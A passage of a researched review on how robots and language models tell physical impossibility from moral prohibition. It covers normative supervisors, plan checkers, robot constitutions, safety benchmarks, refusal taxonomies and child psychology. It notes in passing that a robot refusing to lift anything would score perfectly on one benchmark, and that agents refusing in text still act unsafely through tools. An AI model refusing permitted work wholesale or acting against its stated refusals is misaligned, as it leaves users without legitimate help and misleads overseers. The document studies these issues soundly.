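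On the choice between one mechanism and two, the proofs support the modest conclusion that a small component with explicit rules is easier to check than a large program in which ethics and navigation share one score. This advantage comes from keeping norms explicit and together, and it would be just as helpful for a component that held safety limits on speed or load.

### A supervisor for an agent that learns

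The case for a separate component is stronger when the rest of the robot learns from rewards, since a designer can't simply insert a rule into a learned table of numbers. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a *normative supervisor* for such agents in 2021. At each step, the supervisor receives the state of the environment and the actions open to the agent. It turns the state into a list of facts, adds the norms and passes everything to SPINdle, a theorem prover for defeasible deontic logic. It then returns the actions that comply with the norms, and the agent takes the one it has learned to value most. If no action complies, another part of the supervisor scores each action by how much of the norm system it violates and returns the least bad.

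Neufeld later used the same supervisor during training. The agent can then take any action, but receives a punishment whenever SPINdle proves that the action was forbidden. The agent totals these punishments separately from its ordinary rewards. Doubling every punishment doubles every behaviour's total, so it doesn't change which behaviour has the fewest violations. The designer still has to decide how to combine the two totals, either by giving norms strict priority or by finding a large enough weight for them.

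The test was a simplified game of Pac-Man on a five-by-three grid with one ghost. Eating the ghost earned 200 points, but a norm required Pac-Man to be benevolent. Under two "counts as" rules, eating a blue ghost counted as eating a person, and eating a person counted as not being benevolent. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

| Where the supervisor acted | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
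|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Only as a filter during play | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Only during training | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| In both | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter stopped every violation but made the agent play badly. Neufeld compares such an agent to a car that finds out a road is private only when it gets there, and has to turn back when it could have taken another route from the start. Training with punishments taught the agent to plan around the norm, but it still ate a ghost in about one game in seven. Combining the filter with punishments gave the best results. In those 1,000 games, Pac-Man ate only one ghost, by accident, when he ran into it just as he ate the pellet that made it edible.

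These figures are evidence against complete separation at run time. The agent did best when information about the norms had already shaped what it proposed, with the filter serving mostly as a safeguard.

A separate list of norms has a clear advantage when the norms change. In a larger maze with a blue and an orange ghost, Neufeld added a permission to eat the blue one. The filtered agent then ate 0.831 blue ghosts per game, up from 0.002, and no orange ones. The agent trained with punishments kept avoiding both. Its learned description of the maze recorded how many ghosts were near but not their colour, so it could not act on the new permission. It began eating blue ghosts only after Neufeld gave it separate measurements for each colour. A norm is therefore easy to replace only if the component that has to follow it can detect what the norm is about.

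Later methods deal with changing norms in other ways. Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2025) use norms that change over time to guide the planning itself. AIhub's *Combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) describes a method that treats each norm as a separate objective for a learning agent. This method builds on an earlier one that set punishments by trial and error and needed retraining whenever a norm changed.

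### When every option breaks a norm

In the larger maze, Pac-Man could end up trapped between the two ghosts while both were edible, with no choice but to eat one. A filter can then pick the less serious violation, but it can't prevent the agent from getting trapped. Giving norms strict priority in training led to a different failure, in which Pac-Man stayed at his starting position, where he could not violate any norms.

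The supervisor also handles contrary-to-duty obligations poorly. Suppose a robot ought to brake, and if it doesn't brake, it ought to steer away. It can brake, steer or carry on. The supervisor includes a strict rule that the robot can take only one action at a time, so an obligation to brake implies a prohibition on steering and carrying on. Both then receive the same punishment, although steering is clearly better. Neufeld suggests grading the punishments by how much of the norm system an action violates.

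The supervisor in *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) works out which obligations hold after each available action, counts the unmet ones and passes along the actions with the fewest. It uses a form of answer set programming with operators for obligation. One of these operators represents an unfulfilled obligation, which allows rules such as "if you are not at a safe place, head towards one".

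The filter was tested on a simulated taxi in a city where rain can turn into a hurricane. A taxi with a passenger must be at the destination or, since it can't be there the moment the passenger gets in, heading there. In a hurricane, it must be somewhere safe or on its way to safety. In 100 test runs with the filter, the taxi always headed for safety when it should have. Without the filter, it failed to do so an average of 6.97 times per run. With the filter, successful deliveries fell from 98 to 55 percent, because the taxi sometimes waited in a safe place until time ran out. Some of that drop results from following the norms, since a taxi should not finish every trip in a hurricane.

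Counting violations treats them all as equal. The supervisor compares the values behind the violated norms, ranking safety above duty, only when several actions tie. It would therefore choose an action that breaks one norm about safety over an action that breaks two norms about punctuality.

The supervisor can also explain its choices. In one example, a passenger asks the taxi to go east to a hotel, but it goes west. The explanation is that a hurricane counts as an emergency, that the taxi is not yet somewhere safe and must head towards safety, and that going east would put duty ahead of safety. This tells the passenger much more than a report that the route is blocked. However, the explanations don't cover inability, because the supervisor receives only the actions available in the current state. If a fallen tree blocked the road east and the program had removed that option, the supervisor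 would not judge whether the taxi should have gone that way. The same limitation applies to a simulated search-and-rescue agent in *Moral Rebel Agents* (2026), which compares its next step with other feasible actions and switches if one leads to a better state, such as one outside a hazard zone. Like the planner with soft norms, both systems fail to detect moral objections to actions that are also impossible.

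### Looking more than one step ahead

Adam and Eiter (2025), in *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, criticise the normative supervisor for missing violations by future actions. They propose instead a planner that takes over once a trained agent has violated a norm. The planner takes the agent's ranking of the actions in each state and searches for a short sequence that avoids further violations while staying as close as possible to the ranking. The agent carries out the first action in the sequence, and the planner searches again.

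The running example is a gardener who has learned to take the fastest route to a target and then receives a new norm against killing plants and frogs. The planner can route around the plants, but the frogs move at random, so it has to show that no movement of the frogs within the next few steps could lead to a death. A route on which the gardener might miss every frog isn't enough. A gardener who insists on this guarantee may never reach the target, so the designer can let the planner accept a violation at a penalty. Checking every possibility takes a lot of computation, so the plans are short.

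The planner can't look ahead without its own description of walls, movements and frogs. The consequence engine likewise needs a simulator, and the taxi's supervisor needs rules about where each move leads. All three components therefore reason about the physical world as well as norms. A designer who separates them from the rest of the robot has to maintain two descriptions of that world, and if the two disagree, the norm-checking component may approve a harmful step or forbid a harmless one.

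### Separate descriptions, one calculation

Svegliato and colleagues avoid this duplication. A developer writes a model of the task, with its states, actions and costs, that contains no ethics at all. Separately, the developer writes an *ethical context*, such as a list of forbidden states, and a *moral principle* that determines whether a way of behaving is acceptable in that context. A solver then handles both together:

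maximise *V*(π) subject to ρ(π)

π is a *policy*, which specifies an action for every state. *V*(π) is how well the policy performs the task, and ρ(π) is true if the policy satisfies the moral principle. This design has separate representations but a single reasoner. The components exchange nothing while the robot is running, because the finished policy already takes the norms into account over every future step.

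They tried this on a simulated car that had to cross a city. Its task model measured only time, and an impossible action, such as turning onto a nonexistent road, took infinitely long. Physical limits were thus part of the task model, while norms were constraints on the solution. They measured the *price of morality*, the loss in performance compared with a car that had no ethics. Forbidding the car to exceed the speed limit led to a loss of 15 to 20 percent on three trips. Also forbidding it to drive at the limit in heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to between 21 and 28 percent. A stricter rule, to imitate cautious drivers who avoid motorways and crowded places, led to a loss of 94 percent on one trip and 30 percent on another. A developer can see from such figures how much each norm reduces performance, which is hard to work out when task and ethics share one reward.

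Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics to make the car follow a rule about speed and pedestrians. Each expert did this once by writing an ethical context and once by changing the rewards in the task model. With the ethical context, every resulting policy followed the rule and was as fast as the rule allowed. With changed rewards, most policies either broke the rule or were needlessly slow. Writing the ethical context took 24 minutes on average, and changing the rewards took 45. The sample was small. Changing rewards is also an awkward way to state any firm limit, so an expert using it to keep the car's battery above 20 percent might have had the same trouble.

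*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) sets a similar problem for learning agents, to find the policy that best accomplishes the task while satisfying the norms, but it doesn't yet deal with conflicting norms. In Svegliato and colleagues' system, a conflict between the norms and the task can leave no acceptable policy. They call such a system unrealizable, and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications and perhaps change the task model or the ethical context. The developer would first need to know which norm conflicts with which road. An unsatisfiable core could provide that information, and because the developer wrote the norms and the roads in separate places, it would be clear which constraints in the core were norms and which were roads.

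## Robots run by learned models

In Svegliato and colleagues' test, experts wrote the car's norms by hand and kept them separate. A robot run by a trained neural network may contain no such list. The network learns what robots can do and what they should do from the same examples, and it stores both kinds of knowledge in the same numerical weights.

One of the first robots to plan with a language model kept the two partly apart. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues at Google described it in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022) and called the method SayCan. The robot had a fixed list of skills, such as finding a sponge or picking up a can. At every step, a language model scored how useful each skill would be for the person's request. Another network, trained by trial and error, estimated the robot's chance of succeeding at that skill in its present situation. SayCan multiplied the two numbers, and the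 robot carried out the skill with the highest product:

score = usefulness for the request × chance of success

Suppose that Alice needs a computer and Pepper chooses in this way among the four it could bring. The numbers are invented:

| Pepper brings | Usefulness | Chance of success | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's backpack, with his laptop | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.010 |
| Bob's tablet | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.225 |
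| The office's spare desktop | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| The office's spare tablet | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.090 |

The backpack and the desktop are too heavy, so Pepper's low chance of success rules them out. Nothing rules out Bob's tablet, so Pepper brings it, even though Bob never agreed to lend it.

SayCan scores whether the robot can do an action but not whether it should, so a norm can affect the choice only through the usefulness score. This can happen because language models learn from text in which people object to taking other people's things. Suppose this lowers the usefulness of Bob's tablet to 0.05. Its overall score drops to 0.045, and Pepper brings the office's tablet instead. But if the office's tablet is on a high shelf, where Pepper's chance of getting it is only 0.3, its overall score falls to 0.03 and Pepper takes Bob's. Like the robot with a penalty for entering a private room,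 Pepper violates the norm once the alternative gets hard enough. The usefulness score of 0.05 is also ambiguous, since a tablet with a cracked screen might get the same one.

A designer could fix both problems by adding a third factor for permission, set to zero for anything of Bob's. Pepper could then explain a refusal by naming every factor close to zero (two, for the backpack), which requires only that the factors have separate labels.

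One general-purpose model now handles far more of the judgement in robots. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) reports that within weeks of the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, general-purpose models matched or beat task-specific networks on many robotics benchmarks. In Grid Robotics' proposed design, the model interprets the request, reasons about goals and constraints, and calls on skills such as grasping. A low-level controller keeps the robot stable and within its body's control limits without waiting for the model.

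This division doesn't separate norms from physical limits, because the model has to judge both whether a box is too heavy to carry and whose box it is. The fast monitor that applies fixed safety rules also enforces a norm, since it can make the controller stop the robot when a person walks into the workspace. After each action, the model checks whether the robot accepted the call, whether the action has ended, whether it had the intended physical effect, and whether the user has what they wanted. A robot that had just fetched Bob's tablet for Alice would pass all four checks, because none of them covers whether Bob allowed it.

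### Rules written as sentences

The simplest way to give such a model norms is to write them in ordinary language and have the model read them before it proposes or judges an action. Google DeepMind calls such a list a *robot constitution*. An early one was used in AutoRT (2024), a system in which a language model suggested tasks for a fleet of robots collecting training data. This constitution had three groups of rules. The foundational rules adapted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, beginning with the law against injuring people. The safety rules kept the robots away from things such as living creatures and sharp objects. The embodiment rules recorded, for example, that the robot had only one arm and so couldn't do tasks that need two.

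AutoRT's constitution labelled norms and capability constraints differently, but one model processed both as sentences and applied them in the same way. The design did not guarantee that the model would treat a capability constraint about arms differently from a norm about knives.

*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared many constitutions, some written by people and others generated by a program. It introduced ASIMOV, a benchmark of questions about whether actions are safe, with some scenarios based on hospital injury reports. A companion report, *Gemini Robotics* (2025), defines the benchmark score as the share of yes-or-no answers that agree with people's judgements. Automatically amending the rules raised the score of one generated constitution from 68.7 to 80.6 percent.

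The wording of the norms clearly matters, but a yes-or-no answer doesn't show the reason for it. An answer of "unsafe" gets the same score whether the reason is that the robot would drop a pan of hot oil or that nobody should hand one to a toddler.

The next version of the benchmark tests physical limits directly. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a description of a robot's body and a picture of some objects. In one description, each arm can lift up to 10 kilograms, objects between 10 and 20 kilograms require both arms, and anything heavier must not be lifted. The model must point to the objects that meet these constraints, and pointing to any other object counts as a violation.

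On 164 such pairs of pictures and constraints, the models of September 2025 violated the constraints in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases. They did worst on constraints about the shape and type of the gripper. In one example, the gripper is a simple clamp, and an object held away from its centre of mass would swing out. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all chose an unsafe place to grasp the object.

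Jindal and colleagues group two kinds of constraint together. Some describe the robot's body, such as its payload or reach. Others come from the task, such as keeping things sterile, and a robot can physically violate these, for example by touching a sterile tray with a dirty gripper. Even the payload instruction may mix the two, because the rule about using both arms is a norm if one arm could lift 12 kilograms at some risk. A single violation rate covers both kinds, so a low rate would be evidence of safety but wouldn't show that the model had distinguished limits from norms.

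The same benchmark also uses written scenarios to test models on injuries to people. In one, a three-year-old has a pill in his mouth from his grandmother's pill case. The three largest models identified the most likely injury 92.3 percent of the time on average, and the best model judged the effect of a proposed action correctly 74 percent of the time. The models did worse on questions about their own supposed bodies, but this could be because they have trouble interpreting images. The body questions require pointing at things in a picture, while the injury questions are multiple choice and in text. Jindal and colleagues found that the same models also did worse on injuries when they had to recognise them in videos.

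Models committed fewer violations when they had more time to reason before answering, and models trained on worked examples of such reasoning beat all the others tested. The scoring has a loophole, though, because a model that points at nothing commits no violation, so a robot that refused to lift anything would get a perfect score.

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics ER 2, a reasoning model for robots, in July 2026. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the model follows safety instructions about physical constraints and detects people nearby better than its predecessor and other leading models. It can stop a humanoid robot when someone comes close and resume the work once the area is clear. However, in its model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to rely on the model in safety-critical work such as healthcare or transport.

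The benchmark released with it, ASIMOV-Agentic, is more useful for the question of separation. The model under test directs another network that moves the robot. The skills measured include refusing unsafe calls, predicting whether a task is possible, and asking a person to step in when uncertain (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). Hansen and Xu likewise list enforcing safety constraints and assessing physical feasibility as separate abilities. A model can therefore pass on one and fail on the other, which a single violation rate would hide. The most informative test items would be tasks that are both unsafe and impossible, with credit only for a model that reports both problems.

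### Checking the model's plan

A model can read a rule and still propose a plan that breaks it. Some designers therefore pass the plan to a separate program, as the supervisors for learning agents did. Wen, Ferraro and Matuszek (2024), in *GPT-4 as a Moral Reasoner for Robot Command Rejection*, mention one of these "safety chips", a module that Yang and colleagues added to a robot agent run by a language model. It translates rules from ordinary language into *linear temporal logic*, which adds operators such as "always" (□) and "until" (U) to ordinary logic, and then removes actions that would break them. A rule against entering a resident's private room becomes

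□¬*private_room*

and a rule that the robot must not pick up the knife until the child has left becomes

¬*holding_knife* U *child_gone*

The checker follows the plan step by step and blocks the first action that would make a formula false. If the robot's next step is to pick up the knife while the child is still at the table, the robot has to choose another action.

A payload limit can be written in the same language, as □¬*holding_over_20kg*. As with the planners that use a solver, someone has to label the formulas so that the robot can tell moral norms from physical limits. The translation is also a weak point, because a checker can prove that a plan satisfies a formula but not that the formula matches what the person meant. If the translator writes "the child is not visible" for "the child has left", the robot could release the knife while the child is under the table.

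Formulas of this kind can also be used to evaluate a robot's behavior after it has acted. This suits *vision-language-action models*, networks that turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements and may never produce a written plan. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) reports results from SafeVLA-Bench, which checks recordings of simulated robots against safety rules in temporal logic. Models that completed more than 90 percent of their tabletop tasks were unsafe in 18 to 28 percent of episodes. In another set of simulations, 38 to 56 percent of successful runs broke at least one safety rule.

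Skill at a task is poor evidence that a network has learned the norms that go with it. A demonstration of how to put a cup on a shelf shows the network what success looks like but seldom shows which ways of doing it would be wrong.

*LEASH* (2026) instead checks the robot's work against a safety policy written in words, which the planner also uses. A separate decision model reviews both the scene and the proposal at three points: when the robot receives a task, before each action, and before anything irreversible. *LEASH* tested this on RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots. The benchmark includes tasks the robot should refuse outright, plans it should repair, and hazards that appear only after it has started. The checks reduced harm with all six models tested, and the robots still completed most of the tasks they had completed without them.

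*LEASH* has separate reasoners but one representation of the norms. The ethical car's norms were written separately from the task, but a single solver handled both. Both designs work, which suggests that separate representation and separate reasoning solve different problems. A second reasoner protects against the planner's mistakes, including mistakes about weight as well as ownership.

Software agents offer a simple way to keep the reasons for a refusal distinct. In *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), an agent called MOSAIC makes a plan and can write out a safety check before it either acts or calls a tool for refusing unsafe tasks. Calling that tool ends the job and records a justification. If a robot had this tool and another for reporting that it was unable to do something, a person reading its log could tell the two kinds of refusal apart by the tool called, without interpreting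 any sentences. The log would still be misleading if the network called the wrong tool.

### Impossible instructions and wrongful ones

Many vision-language-action models, when told to pick up a cup that isn't there, will reach for something anyway, which makes inability hard to study in them. Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Do What? Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Reject the Impossible*, trained one to detect when an instruction refers to an object or condition missing from the scene. Their training data pairs instructions that the robot can follow with ones based on a false premise. When the premise is false, the model replies that it is false and, where it can, suggests something that is present.

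A missing cup is a problem with the room rather than the robot, unlike a weak arm, but either can make a task impossible, and the model should report the problem rather than raise a moral objection. The training contains no wrongful instructions. If bleach and a pan of soup are both on the table, "pour the bleach into the soup" has no false premise, so nothing in this training would lead the model to reject it.

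Most tests of wrongful instructions have used other systems. SafeAgentBench gives household agents 750 tasks, such as putting bread on a stove and turning the stove on. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, reports that the most cautious of eight agents rejected only 10 percent of the explicitly hazardous tasks. Those agents planned with language models that are now old, so the figure is weak evidence of how a robot running on GPT-6 Astra would behave. The survey also describes a later benchmark, AgentSafe, on which many agents recognised a hazard but still planned and acted unsafely.

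The evidence lacks a study that tests one model's refusal of both impossible and wrongful instructions, before and after training on only one kind. If a model trained only to reject impossible instructions also began to reject wrongful ones, that would suggest that the two kinds of refusal share some machinery in the network, perhaps a general tendency to refuse. If the model rejected only more impossible instructions, that would at least show that training can change one kind of refusal without the other. ASIMOV-Agentic comes closest to providing the material for such a study, since it tests feasibility and safety on the same model.

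### What "I can't help with that" means

Language models without bodies have produced far more refusals than robots have, and two groups of researchers have classified them. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) collected refusals from public datasets that developers use to train chat models, and defined 16 categories under two main headings. "Should not" covers matters such as illegality, privacy and instructions from the developer. "Cannot" covers missing skills, missing information, requests that make no sense, and *modalities*, as when someone asks a text-only model for a picture.

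GPT-4o proposed labels for 8,650 refusals, and one of eight people checked each refusal and corrected its labels where necessary. More than a quarter of the refusals ended up with more than one label. Four people then independently labelled 501 varied examples. All four agreed on a single category for only 27 percent of these, and for one in ten they used four or more categories between them. Each person's agreement with the majority was between about 0.50 and 0.61, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

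The agreement is moderate, and the examples were chosen for being unusual. The figure also understates how well people can tell the two main headings apart, because two people who label a refusal differently, one as privacy and the other as illegality, count as disagreeing even though both think the model should not comply.

Much of the difficulty came from refusals that gave no reason. In the labelling guide, the model response to a request for tips on getting away with shoplifting is "I can't help with that." The guide labels this "should not", which an annotator can tell only from the request. The same response to a request to lift a piano would be labelled "cannot".

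Some refusals belong under both headings. Von Recum and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a graphic image from a model that can't produce images, a case similar to that of Pepper and the backpack. They conclude that no set of categories could be both complete and free of overlap. However, they trained their automatic classifiers on 104,000 artificial refusals that each had exactly one label, so the training data had no examples of refusals labelled with two reasons. The better classifier agreed with the majority of the human labellers 52 percent of the time, about as often as the best language model they tried.

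In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sorted refusals by the reason the model gives. They sent 200 harmful requests to each of 16 models and got 2,461 refusals in the models' own words. Two of the researchers coded a sample of 100 responses and agreed completely on the reasons. GPT-5.5 matched the human labels for reasons in 72 of the 77 refusals in that sample, then coded the remaining responses.

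| Reason given | Example | Share of refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics | The request would cause harm or break the law | 70.2% |
| None | "I can't help with that." | 23.0% |
| Policy | The model's guidelines forbid it | 6.0% |
| Capacity | The model lacks the information or ability | 0.8% |

GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1 produced 390 of the 567 refusals without a reason. The other models gave no reason in 9 percent of their refusals. Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason 92 percent of the time.

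These figures help show how often "I can't" expresses a norm, although Li and colleagues didn't count the phrase itself. About 90 percent of the refusals contained wording that directly rejects the action, such as "I cannot", "I won't" or "I refuse". Only 19 of the 2,461 refusals gave inability as the reason. So when these models wrote "I can't", they almost never meant that they lacked the ability. But the requests were all harmful, so the study doesn't show what the phrase would mean from a robot that spends its day carrying things for people.

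The coding would also cause trouble with robots because, when a refusal gives several reasons, only the one closest to the words of refusal counts. If Pepper told Alice that it could not bring the backpack because its motors were too weak, and then added that she shouldn't be guessing Bob's password, the refusal would be coded as a matter of capacity. If Pepper gave the same reasons in the opposite order, the refusal would be coded as a matter of ethics.

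### From behaviour to mechanism

The reason a model gives for refusing a command may not be what caused the refusal. Wen and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rank five possible answers to each of eight commands that violated norms, such as an order to knock over a computer monitor. It never ranked obeying among its top three. But it preferred different explanations from the ones people gave, so the same verdict can come with different reasons. The robot was able to carry out all eight commands, so the study could not show whether GPT-4 distinguishes refusals based on norms from refusals based on inability.

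*Beyond Task Success* (2026), a review of research on software agents, reports that models that refuse in text don't reliably refuse when they can act through software tools. A robot's spoken refusal is therefore weak evidence about what its arm will do. What the network has learned about a norm may affect one kind of output and not another.

Behavioural tests can still settle some questions if they vary ability and permission independently. A tester could give Pepper four versions of Alice's request, in which the bag is light or heavy and belongs to Alice or Bob. If Pepper mentions weight for Alice's heavy bag, ownership for Bob's light bag, and both for Bob's heavy bag, the network must carry information that distinguishes the two reasons. If it raises a moral objection to carrying Alice's own heavy bag, it has confused them. A benchmark containing only forbidden tasks, or only impossible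 ones, can't reveal this confusion, because a model that gives the same reason every time would look right.

But even perfect answers to all four versions wouldn't show how the network arrives at them. A program with two reasoners would give the same answers, and so would the single answer set program with `o(Y)` and `unable(Y)`, or a table listing the four cases. Such behaviour therefore establishes something like separate labels, but not separate representations or separate reasoners.

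To learn more, researchers have to look inside the network and change something. Two studies from 2025 did this with language models. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, from the AI company Anthropic, traced which internal *features*, or patterns of activity, led Claude 3.5 Haiku to its answers. One group of features inclined the model to say that it couldn't answer a question, and was active by default until the model recognised the person or thing it was asked about. Refusals of harmful requests involved a different group, which responded to harm. So in this model, at least, saying it couldn't answer and refusing to help started from different features.

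*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found a further division, between a model's judgement that an instruction is harmful and its refusal to follow it. Shifting the model's internal activity in one direction made it treat harmless instructions as harmful. Shifting it in another direction made the model refuse without changing its judgement of whether the instruction was harmful. The grounds for a refusal can thus be represented separately from the act of refusing. If several kinds of grounds lead to the same words, this would help explain why a model can say "I can't help with that" for such different reasons.

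Neither study compared a wrongful request with one beyond a robot's strength. A missing fact about someone is different from a weak arm, and a language model has information about the arm only because its instructions describe it. Such a comparison could start with Alice's four requests. Researchers could record the network's activity on each and look for one pattern that follows the weight of the bag and another that follows its owner. They could then alter the weight pattern to see whether Pepper's answer about Bob's rights changes, and alter the ownership pattern to see whether its answer about the weight changes. If neither answer changed, the network would have something close to separate representations, even though nobody designed them. It could still use either one process or two to turn those patterns into a decision.

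## How people tell "cannot" from "should not"

Adults with time to think have little trouble telling whether an action is impossible, like lifting a bag that is too heavy, or wrong, like stealing one. Psychologists have found that the distinction weakens when people must answer within about a second and a half, and that young children often don't make it at all. A mind can apparently treat wrong and impossible actions alike at first and separate them later, and roboticists could design robots to do the same.

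### Answers in a second and a half

Phillips and Cushman (2017), in *Morality Constrains the Default Representation of What Is Possible*, asked people whether 144 events of five types were possible. In one scenario, Josh's car breaks down on his way to catch a flight, and the events are hailing a taxi (ordinary), fixing the car by banging on it (improbable), teleporting to the airport (physically impossible), sneaking onto public transport (immoral) and selling his car for a ride (irrational). Half the participants had to answer within 1.5 seconds, and the other half had time to reflect.

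Harvard Gazette's *Me, steal?* (2017) reports that people who had time called a quarter of the immoral actions impossible, while people in a hurry called as many as half impossible. Phillips's *By default, people treat immoral actions as impossible*, in TheScienceBreaker, gives almost 40 percent for hurried answers, but it counts immoral and irrational actions together. That may explain the lower figure, since Phillips (2017) reports in another summary that haste affected answers about irrational actions less. On either figure, people in a hurry still called at least half of the actions possible.

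Random guessing by hurried people is unlikely to explain the rise from a quarter to a half. Guessing would push every answer towards 50 percent, including answers about whether Josh could hail a taxi, but answers about ordinary actions hardly changed. Haste also doesn't make people answer "no" to every hard question. *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of this research, reports that people take longer to judge improbable events than ordinary or impossible ones, yet time pressure doesn't make adults deny improbable events more often.

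Two findings by Phillips and Cushman suggest that hurried people aren't just misreading "possible" as "acceptable". Results were similar when they asked what someone "could", "might" or "may" do, so the effect doesn't depend on one word. They also found that judgments about whether someone was forced to act, which depend on what else the person could have done, followed the hurried answers about possibility more closely than the reflective ones. That would be odd if the hurried answers were only misreadings.

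Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the experiment as a registered report, meaning that a journal reviewed the plan before they collected their data. They found the effect again, and found that it varied with how wrong the action was, for example between killing a person and torturing a child.

People treat physical limits, like norms, as matters of degree. Goulding and colleagues describe studies in which adults rated a spell for levitating a bowling ball as harder than one for levitating a basketball, though nobody can do either.

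Watkins and Brandt then moved the stories to a war, where soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If people's first reaction takes account of the norms in force, the new setting should change which killings they call impossible. The war setting did not have the effect Watkins and Brandt expected. One explanation is that the first reaction depends on how bad an action usually is, and that exceptions need more thought. Another is that most participants have little experience of the norms of war. A robot whose first check relied on how bad an action usually is would have the same fault as DIARC's original list of forbidden actions, which applied the washroom rule in the corridor.

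### Could it happen, and would it be okay?

Melissa doesn't want to go to school because she will miss her mother. In one of eight stories that Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, told to 80 children and 101 adults, there were five ways to solve her problem:

- Ordinary: she and her mother agree to do something special after school.
- Impossible: she snaps her fingers and it is suddenly Saturday.
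- Improbable: her mother comes along to all her classes.
- Unconventional: she wears her pyjamas to school.
- Immoral: she tells her mother that the school is closed.

The participants judged whether each event could happen in real life and whether it would be okay. The children were aged three and a half to ten and a half. The youngest mixed up the two questions, judging that lying to a parent was impossible and that floating in the air was wrong.

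In a second study, Shtulman and Phillips instead asked 74 children and 78 adults whether each event would require magic or deserve punishment. A child might take "could she lie?" to mean "should she lie?", but a question about magic is harder to misread that way. The confusion still appeared, but Goulding and colleagues note that across studies children say an event needs magic somewhat less often than they say it can't happen, so the wording of the question probably explains part of the result.

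Pabla and colleagues (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, tested the wording in another way, by asking children aged four to seven what had already happened, such as whether anyone had ever cheated in a game in real life. A child who says no to that question isn't just expressing disapproval. The children mostly said yes to ordinary events and no to improbable ones, with immoral events in between, and their answers followed the same pattern when they were asked what could happen.

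Shtulman and Phillips conclude that people have to learn the difference between "could" and "should". On their account, young children separate ordinary events from abnormal ones but don't yet represent what rules out each abnormal event. Children's explanations fit this account. When asked why nobody can walk through a wall, four-year-olds give answers such as "you would hit your head", while a ten-year-old might explain that "walls are hard and so are people". The four-year-olds are right that the event can't happen, but they don't identify what prevents it. Similarly, when a planner with unlabelled preconditions fails to find a plan, it doesn't identify whether a physical limit or a norm is the reason.

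### Why children deny what they have done themselves

Children lie and cheat, so it is strange that they call lying and cheating impossible. Goulding and colleagues compare three main explanations.

On the *circumstances* account, a child tries to imagine how an event could come about and calls it impossible if nothing comes to mind. On the *precedent* account, the child searches memory for something similar. Evidence supports both accounts. Children are more willing to accept that someone could have a pet zebra after hearing about someone with a pet elephant. An explanation of how a juicer works makes them more willing to accept that cauliflower juice is possible if the example is pickle juice, but not if it is apple juice. Neither account explains well why a child would call lying impossible, because children know from experience how it happens and that it has happened before.

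The *normative* account better explains how children judge lying. It holds that children haven't fully separated what can happen from what should, so a question about one also makes them think about the other. It predicts that they will deny the possibility of wrongful events more firmly than that of strange ones, but studies consistently find the opposite. Children also call improbable acts impossible more often than they say those acts deserve punishment, and their answers about punishment generally don't predict their answers about possibility.

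Another proposal, from Ronfard and colleagues in 2025, is that children reconsider a first answer only when they feel unsure of it. Young children may be poor at noticing that they are unsure. But a child who knows very little about juicers may feel quite certain that nobody can drink onion juice, and being better at noticing doubt wouldn't help that child. Children's knowledge and their ability to notice doubt also improve over the same years, so the effects are hard to separate.

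Goulding and colleagues judge that no account is decisive and that several processes probably contribute. This is a serious gap for roboticists hoping to learn from children, because each account implies a different fix. If children put everything that doesn't happen into one category, the fix is to divide that category. If they lack examples, the fix is to provide more. If they don't notice their own uncertainty, the fix is a better trigger for reconsidering.

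Reflection seems to help people tell "cannot" from "should not". Researchers measure it in children with brainteasers such as "What do cows drink?", where the tempting answer is milk. Children who do well on these are better at making the distinction, even after allowing for age. They judge that a child could lie to her mother but shouldn't, and that making a cake appear by magic would be fine but can't be done. The cake is like the sandwich in the house without food, which a robot is allowed to make but can't.

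### When moral judgments speed up

The studies of Josh's predicament tested whether morality affects judgments of possibility. Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, tested whether judgments of possibility also affect moral judgments. They began from the principle that "ought" implies "can". If people's first reaction is that an action is impossible, they should also be less ready to say that someone ought to do it.

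One study used 12 stories with 20 actions each, or 240 in all. In one story, Emily has baked a cake for her son's class and realises just before serving it that it contains nuts, and one child is allergic to nuts. A group of 584 people answered one of five moral questions about every action: whether it was acceptable, whether it was okay, whether others would approve of it, whether it should be allowed, or whether the person should do it. Another 192 people judged whether the actions were possible. Some participants in each group had 1.55 seconds per action, and the rest had as long as they liked.

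The table shows how haste changed the answers. The entries on the possibility of ordinary and improbable actions come from Goulding and colleagues' review.

| Type of action | One of Emily's options | "Is it possible?" | "Is it permissible?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Serve ice cream instead | No more denials | Slightly more denials |
| Improbable | Discover a nut-free cake in the house | No more denials | More denials |
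| Irrational | Postpone the party for a month | More denials | More denials |
| Immoral | Lie that the cake is nut-free | More denials | No clear change |
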